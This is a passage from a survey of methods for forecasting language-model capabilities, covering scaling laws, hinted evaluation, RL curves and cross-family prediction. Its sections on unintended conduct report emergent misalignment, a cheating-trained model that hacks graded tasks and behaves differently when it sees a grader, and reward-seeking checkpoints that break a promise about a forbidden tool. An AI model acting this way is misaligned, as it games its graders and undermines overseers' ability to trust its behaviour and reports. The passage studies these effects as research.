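| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05%, relative to the measured pass rate, is in the first row of the last column. The largest error in that column is 19%, on Emoji Movie, where the model guesses a film from emojis. The extrapolation was also short. Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

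On five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, the pass rate improved faster and faster as the models grew, so the straight line would have given too low a forecast. Hu and colleagues showed that if a task were a chain of reasoning steps that each follow the formula, progress should slow down, because the slowest-improving step eventually holds the others back. They suggest that a model has several ways of solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A formula that combines two ways of solving the task fitted the curves better, but they didn't test whether it could predict them.

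### How far attempts can take a forecast

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used checkpoints of the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each test. Their score was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and their formula was

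−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

with separate constants for each k. They repeatedly fitted it to cheaper checkpoints and forecast the result of the most expensive one.

On GSM8K, forecasts for one or 100 attempts became useful once the largest checkpoint in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required about a thirtieth. For one or 100 attempts, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at around 10%. If the true pass rate were 2%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 1.4% or 3.0%. A developer could conclude from either figure that the model will rarely succeed, but not much more.

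The fitted constants are less trustworthy than the forecasts. With few attempts per problem, the formula's E was about 2, which implies that even unlimited compute would raise the GSM8K pass rate to only 14%. A second formula, fitted to the same checkpoints but treating parameters and training tokens separately, had an E of 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The formula's constants stayed stable on GSM8K even when estimated from models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but on MATH they were stable only down to about 100 times less. The forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts made from compute. A developer would first have to predict the large model's probability for the reference solution, so this is another two-step method.

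Compute and attempts can also go into one formula. Krajewski and colleagues did this for HumanEval with

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

where Q is the pass@k score. The last term lets extra attempts help larger models by a different amount. They fitted it to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with up to 32 attempts, and the average error on the remaining data was 2.8 points.

All these methods need a fast, reliable way to check large numbers of answers. Ten thousand attempts at each of 128 problems produce 1.28 million answers for a single checkpoint. The methods work poorly on multiple-choice tests, because correct guesses hide small real improvements.

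Solving a problem at least once in many attempts may also measure a different ability from solving it in one. Van Adrichem's group ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, by pass@k and by ordinary scoring. Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means chance agreement, fell from 0.62 with 5 attempts to 0.05 with 50.

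### Fine-tuning the small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a small model on examples of a task makes its score rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model. More examples move the rise further. They described the score with a flat line followed by a sloping one:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

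L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then made E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = a(ln D)^b + c

A forecaster fine-tunes small models on different numbers of examples, fits both formulas together, and sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary test prompt. The result is the loss at which models should start to do the task without fine-tuning.

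Snell and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public model family. They fitted the formulas to models with 3 billion parameters and used models with 7 billion and 13 billion to find the loss at which the rise actually began. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of that loss. They then removed the more capable small checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast.

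| Test | Compute at the rise relative to the largest run in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× |

The standard for a successful forecast was fairly loose, since a forecast only had to be within 0.1 nats. By the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, lowering the loss by that much takes about five times the compute for a model trained with 10²² FLOPs. A forecast could therefore count as correct even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than how far ahead it was forecasting. Several forecasts were much closer than 0.1 nats, but on GSM8K one failed between two that succeeded, which suggests that noise in the small checkpoints affects the forecasts.

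The most ambitious forecast was about APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three, Snell and colleagues estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would start to make progress at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion). They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to test this estimate.

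Fine-tuning needs training examples for the task but doesn't need a stronger model. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. They also warn that the method may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as those for AI agents. An early forecast would often be most useful for those tasks.

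### Giving the models hints

Van Adrichem's group left the models unchanged and made the problems easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* describes three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution, but with a random fraction 1 − H of the words hidden.
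- **Mixing:** a stronger model helps to choose each token. The program multiplies the stronger model's token scores by H and adds them to the small model's, before converting the total into probabilities.

At H = 0, the problem is unchanged. The worked solutions leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it.

Scores rose smoothly with H, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The group therefore fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

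score = max(F, B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−z)))

z = β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃

F is a floor for models that almost always fail, B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve, and the three β constants show how much compute and hints help. To forecast a large model's score without hints, the forecaster enters the model's compute and sets H to zero.

An invented example shows why hinted scores contain the missing information. Let β₁ = 2, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = −47, with a curve that runs from 0% to 100%.

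| Hint level | Score at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Score at 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

On most tests, both values in the first row would look like zero. But we can see from the lower rows that ten times the compute raises z by 2 and each unit of hint raises it by 4. At 10²⁰ FLOPs and H = 2, z is 1. Increasing compute to 10²³ FLOPs adds 6 and removing the hint subtracts 8, so z becomes −1 and the forecast is 26.9%.

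The calculation works only if the hint is worth the same amount of compute at every model size. The kind of help also matters. If a program simply supplies the right answer on 30% of the problems, every model that would otherwise score zero scores 30%, so the scores still don't show which model is better. The paper proves that this is true of any hint whose effect depends only on the model's original score.

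### Results on Delphi

The group tested Delphi models on GSM8K at twelve compute budgets and averaged results over three seeds at every budget below 10²³ FLOPs. For mixing, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the stronger model and included the worked solution in its prompt.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. The paper fits the ordinary sigmoid to several sets of models, so the forecasts are easy to confuse.

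| Forecast | Models in the fit | Result for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, read at H = 0 | Up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | Within 3 points |
| Ordinary sigmoid | Up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | 13 points too low |
| Ordinary sigmoid | Up to 10²² FLOPs | 12 points too low |
| Ordinary sigmoid | Three smallest models | Too high |

Adding models with up to 100 times more compute hardly helped the ordinary fit, because scores stayed near the floor until compute reached 10²² FLOPs. With mixing, the error averaged 3.3 points over nine choices of small models, and the largest was 6.6.

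The group also tried the two-step method, which first forecasts the loss on the worked solutions. When both steps used only small Delphi models, the forecast score was close to zero, an error of 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger outside models fixed the conversion curve, but the loss forecast was still too inaccurate when the fit left out several of the larger models. This inaccuracy had a large effect on the forecast score because the largest Delphi model is near the steep part of the curve.

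Using only the original seed at each budget, instead of several, raised mixing's average error from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Truncation and masking were also less accurate separately on long extrapolations, with one giving forecasts well above the true score and the other well below. Averaging their forecasts gave a much better result, but the errors may not cancel on another task. The small models could make little use of these hints. Below 10²² FLOPs, Delphi models got at most 12% of the problems right even when the prompt contained the whole solution up to the answer.

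### Other model families and what hints require

The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of post-trained models, using AIME and HLE. Across all families and tests, including Delphi, the median error was 21 points with an ordinary sigmoid and 4.3 with hints. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was more accurate than the sigmoid forecast in 17 of 19 comparisons.

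The 21 points make the improvement look larger than it would against a sensible baseline. A sigmoid fitted to two or three near-zero scores can be wildly wrong. In the AIME example, it was off by 88 points, while a guess of zero was off by 12 and the hinted forecast by 3. Hints still clearly improved on the guess of zero, but by less than they improved on the sigmoid. The models within a family had also gone through post-training, so they didn't differ only in scale.

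The researchers chose the shape of their formula after looking at scores from all the models, including the large ones they later held out, so the backtest partly relied on the scores it was meant to predict.

Hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME and HLE the researchers generated them with leading AI models, and kept only the HLE questions for which they could get a correct one. So the method can predict when a cheaper or smaller model will be able to do something that people or other models can already do, but can't easily be used for problems that nobody has solved.

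Mixing also requires a stronger model with the same vocabulary. When the researchers used a stronger model from the Qwen2.5 family, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. The smaller models' token scores were closer together, so the stronger model had more influence on the answer. Rescaling the token scores reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points.

### Starting a coding agent partway through

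Hints can also help with tasks that take many steps. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program until its tests pass. A model without post-training almost never completes such a task, because it can't reliably issue the commands. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (*Before They Can Solve*, 2026) started these models partway through a successful attempt by a stronger model. To choose the starting point, they replayed the attempt, ran the tests after every change to the code, and found the first change that made the tests pass. The small model took over just before that change.

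They tried this on ten pretrained models whose post-trained versions had known scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each model got up to 32 tries at each starting point. The rank correlation between the models' success rates and the post-trained scores was 0.95, where 1 means the same order. For ordinary HumanEval scores, it was −0.39, so that short programming test did not predict which model would make the best agent.

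The loss on the successful change was just as informative, with a correlation of 0.96, and took much less compute to measure because the model doesn't have to write anything. But ten models are a small sample, and their developers had used different post-training methods. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the models the same fine-tuning, the order stayed the same, with scores of 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. Such a ranking helps a developer choose which model to train further, but it doesn't forecast the score that the chosen model will reach.

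## Predicting what reinforcement learning and fine-tuning will do

Post-training can change a model's abilities so much that its pretraining loss becomes a poor guide to them. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because it measures only the raw pretrained model. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but its score of 137 ranks third.

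These models may differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the figures don't measure its effect exactly. But they show that a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

### Continued training

Developers often train a pretrained model further on a narrower mixture of text. The target is still a loss, so the methods for pretraining carry over almost unchanged. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* describes two ways to forecast the final loss on mathematical text. One uses a familiar formula:

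L = E + A(C/10¹⁸)^(−α)

C is the compute used to pretrain the model, and L is the model's loss after continued training. Each combination of data mixture and learning rate gets its own curve, fitted to models with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The fit excludes the models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, so the curves are extrapolated to at most about 33 times the compute of the largest fitted model. They can't forecast the result of a mixture that nobody tried on the small models.

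The other method starts from the early part of the run itself:

L(τ) = F + A·g(τ)

Here τ is the fraction of the run completed, A is the total drop in loss and F is the final loss. The function g falls from 1 to 0 over the run, and the forecaster has to choose its shape. One option is an exponential, g(τ) = (e^(−rτ) − e^(−r))/(1 − e^(−r)). Suppose the loss has fallen by 0.10 nats in the first fifth of the run. The forecast total drop is then 0.21 nats if r = 3 and 0.35 nats if r = 1. The forecaster can work out which value of r is right only from the slight bend in the loss curve during that first fifth.

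### The saturating curve of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the pretraining loss that falls smoothly for as long as anyone has looked. On problems with checkable answers, the natural measure is the pass rate, which can't exceed 100% and usually levels off well below it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe its course with an S-shaped curve:

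R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before the run, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B, the efficiency exponent, sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Well past the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, so with B = 2 each doubling of compute cuts it to about a quarter.

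The curve is most useful when a developer has to choose between two recipes. In this invented example, both recipes start from a pass rate of 25% and have B = 2. Recipe X has a ceiling of 52% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), while recipe Y has a ceiling of 61% and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.5% | 32.2% |
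| 4,000 | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| 8,000 | 50.4% | 53.8% |
| 16,000 | 51.6% | 58.9% |
| 32,000 | 51.9% | 60.4% |

A developer who stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours and compared the scores would pick the wrong recipe. In real runs, Khatri and colleagues found that using larger batches and increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens each slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

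Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made the fitted constants unstable.

The longest test used ScaleRL, the best recipe they found. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 and extended the curve to 45,000. In both cases, the later measurements lie close to the extended curves on the graphs. Three repeats of a shorter ScaleRL run gave a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points on the ceiling.

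### How much of a forecast this is

These are numerical forecasts, but their extrapolation ratios are only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 33 for the continued-training forecasts and 333 for the pretraining loss of the largest Delphi model. A run past its midpoint also has little left to gain. In the invented example, recipe Y gains only 1.5 points between 16,000 and 32,000 GPU-hours, so predicting no change would be off by less than the margin between repeated runs. Close agreement on a graph is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the forecast is also clearly more accurate than a prediction of no change.

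Forecasting earlier would be more useful, but the ceiling is almost impossible to estimate at that stage. Far below the midpoint, the gain is roughly (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks just like a low ceiling with an early one. For example, a third curve with a ceiling of 97% and a midpoint of 5,700 GPU-hours differs from recipe Y's by less than 0.1 points at 1,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the third curve reaches 89% and recipe Y's reaches 59%. The forecaster has to wait until the curve starts to bend, which is probably part of why forecasts of reward curves from the first fifth of a run did so much worse.

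The method also needs a stable recipe, and some of the settings that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. A setting's effect on the fitted ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference to the same model under the finished version.

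The pass rate was measured on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, it kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving, so even a correct forecast of the pass rate would have wrongly suggested progress there. Khatri and colleagues did see related gains on such benchmarks with ScaleRL, but they don't forecast them.

Each curve also describes only one model. The mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, and nobody could have predicted this from the smaller model's curve. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and training data to future work. Until somebody finds one, a developer can't forecast a large reinforcement learning run before it starts, which a scaling ladder makes possible for pretraining.

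A different approach is to forecast the model's parameters. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that over 99% of the improvement in reasoning comes from the largest rank-1 part of the matrix of weight changes made by reinforcement learning. A rank-1 part can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Because this part changes roughly linearly during training, Yuchen and colleagues extrapolated it from a short early stretch of the run and put the result into the model. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. They tested their findings on 13 models and 10 training algorithms, so the pattern isn't limited to one model or algorithm. But someone still has to choose how far to extend the line, and its slope doesn't indicate where the pass rate will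 level off.

### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

A developer may also let a model try each problem many times and measure its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Earlier studies found that −ln of the average pass@k falls as a power law in k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because if a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster than any power law.

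This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. The table gives the expected number still unsolved on a hypothetical test of 1,000 problems, divided into groups of 900, 90, 9 and 1, where each group's pass rate is a tenth of the previous group's.

| Pass rate per attempt | Problems | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 314 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
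| 1% | 90 | 81 | 33 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 405 | 42 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

Every row eventually drops to nearly zero, but as one group does, the next starts to make up most of the total. The total therefore falls by about a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. With more very hard problems, it would fall more slowly. In general, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the exponent is b only if the density of problems near a pass rate of zero behaves like p^(b−1).

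The power law lasts only as long as there are harder problems left to solve. In the example, no harder group is left after 10,000 attempts, so the total starts to fall exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues explain a real exception in the same way. It comes from data on jailbreaking, in which someone keeps trying altered versions of a harmful request until a model complies. The power law held over 159 requests for most of the models, but Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, and its failures fell faster than a power law.

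Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the pass rates on single attempts, including the share of problems too hard to have produced any success yet, and calculate the rest of the curve from it instead of extending a line. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting the line directly, and the method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to match the line's accuracy. It produces a numerical forecast, but that forecast depends on the shape of the distribution in the region where the forecaster has the least data.

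### Changes in conduct that nobody aimed for

All the forecasts so far concern scores that the developer was trying to raise, but training can also change a model's behaviour in situations the developer wasn't thinking about. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code full of vulnerabilities and backdoors, and it began to behave badly in general. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, gave money-making tips that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

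The result surprised the researchers. Surprise is weaker evidence than a registered forecast that fails, but here the difficulty was knowing what to forecast. Someone could have predicted exactly how often the model would write insecure code and still have had no reason to ask it about Hitler. In a follow-up, the researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and it then expressed 19th-century views about women.

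Bad behaviour learned in one setting does not always spread to others. In an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic, described by Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, hacked and cheated on many other graded tasks. But it refused, as the normal model would, when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it also refused to escape to the internet. It did such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

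So a forecaster who generalized from the insecure code experiment would have been wrong about Hacker Opus. The two experiments used different models and different training, and nobody has determined which difference explains the different results. For now, it is hard to predict the direction of such side effects, and harder to predict their rate.

### Measuring reward-seeking during a run

Hacker Opus behaved differently when it knew about a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure that tendency. A model is reward-seeking, in the paper's sense, if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

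They therefore separate the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers Python code in style A and the user prefers style B. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the percentage of the time the first copy uses style A minus the percentage for the second copy. If the first copy uses style A 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points. The gap is zero if neither preference affects the model's code, and negative if the model follows the user's preference.

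Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. The gaps stayed small when the documents set the user against the developer, or either of them against a fictional EU law. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then faced a task it couldn't complete without it. What the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept its promise, but this belief had much less effect on the early checkpoint.

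The measure seems to work. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps were in favour of the party it had learned to please.

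They expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, but don't predict by how much. Nobody fitted a curve to the early checkpoints to predict the gap at the late ones, though the method would allow it. The evidence also comes from one run without safety training, so it is weak evidence of how released models will behave.

Reward-seeking also makes trends in other measures of conduct harder to trust. IT之家 reports from Kaplan's article that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls as models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being tested, and a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being graded would get the same scores.

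### Which traits spread

A theory of conduct would have to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training changes that answer's frequency, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which favours traits that occur together with reward. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait scores themselves.

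Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a problem end with a cheerful remark, and that those answers are right 60% of the time while the others are right 40% of the time. If a training step makes right answers 10% more common relative to wrong ones, the share with a cheerful remark rises to 20.3%, even if the remark has no effect on correctness. If training only changes how common the original answers are in this way, the share stops rising at 27%, when every answer is right, because 12 of every 44 originally right answers had the remark. The initial correlation between the remark and correctness gives the direction of the change, but the eventual size of the change depends on how that correlation fades during training.

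*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports something similar in a real model. The researchers trained the model on GSM8K for 20 steps and tracked patterns of activity inside the network, holding the trait scores fixed so that only selection could operate. A pattern's initial correlation with reward matched the direction of its change, but the size and path of the change could differ between patterns. The Price equation accounted for the changes accurately, but applying it requires the correlation at every step, and a forecaster knows only the first ones.

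*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

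Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of practice evenly over 10 environments. A habit that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds. With 1,000 environments, it gets a single round. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it can get up to 1,000 rounds in either case. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in the training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. When the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line. If the slope of that line were −1, a model in which reward-seeking was ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety for it to win. To use such a line on a real run, a developer would need to know how often the model seeks reward before training starts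 and how many of the environments really differ from one another.

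## Predicting scores across different developers' models

Most of the pretraining forecasts described so far need a ladder of models trained with one recipe, which outsiders rarely have. They do have many published models from different developers, usually with only three to five sizes in each family. The same compute can produce very different scores in different families, so forecasters who use these models have to allow for differences in recipe.

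### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaced compute with a measure of ability taken from models' benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks.

Ruan and colleagues first reduced each model's eight scores to a few numbers, which is possible because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight, so they treat it as general ability. It accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more sums, which emphasise reasoning and programming,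 bring the total to about 97%.

Next, they related these abilities to compute within each family. For general ability S, the formula is

S = θ log₁₀(C/10²¹) + ν

where C is the compute, and θ and ν differ between families. Llama 2 has θ = 0.52 and ν = −0.92, while Qwen1.5 has 0.43 and −0.52. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs therefore has an S of 0.34, and a Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to match it. A forecaster can express any model's ability in Llama 2 compute this way, even if the developer has kept the real compute secret. Compute explained over 90% of the variation in S within each family, but a close fit is easy to get for a family like Llama 2, which has only three models.

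Finally, a sigmoid converts the abilities into a score on a new task. The full method uses all three abilities, with weights fitted to that task. For unscrambling the letters of a word, the fitted curve is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(2.00x − 6.11)))

where x is log₁₀ of the equivalent Llama 2 compute divided by 10²¹. It gives 11% at 10²³ FLOPs, 47% at 10²⁴ and 87% at 10²⁵.

### Predicting one test from others

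Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and tested them on the other 30, using four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores, so Ruan's team fitted the curves only to models with at most a quarter of that compute. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the held-out models in percentage points.

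| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The comparison favours the abilities, because the forecaster sees the large model's scores on the other benchmarks. The method therefore predicts an existing model's score on one test from its scores on several others, which is useful when the new test is expensive to run. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, the forecaster would first have to extrapolate its family's trend to more compute, often from only three to five models.

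The best-known result concerns AI agents. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and predicted their scores. The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where they included GPT-4. Programming scores had a large weight in both predictions. GPT-4's scores couldn't have been forecast from compute, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. But this was a backtest with very few held-out models, and GPT-4's ordinary benchmark scores had already shown that it was much stronger than the models used to fit the predictions.

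The method can also predict how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. On GSM8K, the fitted curves give scores of 7% without written reasoning and 19% with it at 10²³ FLOPs of Llama 2 compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, they give 18% and 64%, so the benefit grows from 12 points to 46. The typical errors on held-out models were about 5 points without written reasoning and 8 with it.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. Predictions based on abilities again beat those based on compute, although predictions of GSM8K scores without written reasoning were somewhat off. Because the formulas were published before the test, these results are better evidence than the backtests.

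An independent test also supported the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and predicted scores on 19 held-out tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The method did better than model size alone on all 19, with an average squared error 59% lower. However, the main ability it extracted was largely a stand-in for model size, which typically explained about half of its variation. Kearns's own method, which treats size and ability separately, had an even lower average error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

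### The best score for a given amount of compute

Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, so the average published model is a poor guide to what a developer's planned model could score after good post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, which they call the capability boundary. They used about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and tested about 2,400 more models themselves, on six benchmarks.

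The boundary is a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute. The fit penalises a model's score 49 times as heavily for each point above the curve as for each point below it. With 100 models at the same compute, raising the curve by one point adds 0.02 to the total penalty for each model below the curve and removes 0.98 for each model above it, so the total is lowest when about two models remain above the curve.

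Using the best model instead would make the estimate depend on flukes and on how many models people trained. One small model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

The table gives the estimated boundary for a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
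| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with harder questions than MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether such boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a boundary to each of the first three, and tested it on models from the next period. The share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models scored above the earliest boundary.

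A coverage error of 2 points doesn't show that a boundary is useful. A boundary of 100% for every model would have exactly the same error, because no model could score above it. The penalty used to fit the curve is a better test because it also depends on how far below the boundary models score. On newer models, this penalty was about a fifth lower for the sigmoid than for a flat boundary that ignored compute, so taking compute into account helped moderately. The test covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it extrapolated a few months ahead but not to larger runs.

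In the researchers' own tests, which covered models released up to March 2026, the best scores on most tasks were still below the leaderboard boundaries. The main exceptions were again in mathematics. Post-training probably explains part of the difference between tasks. Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so scores on those two had more room to rise with better post-training.

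### Small new models against large old ones

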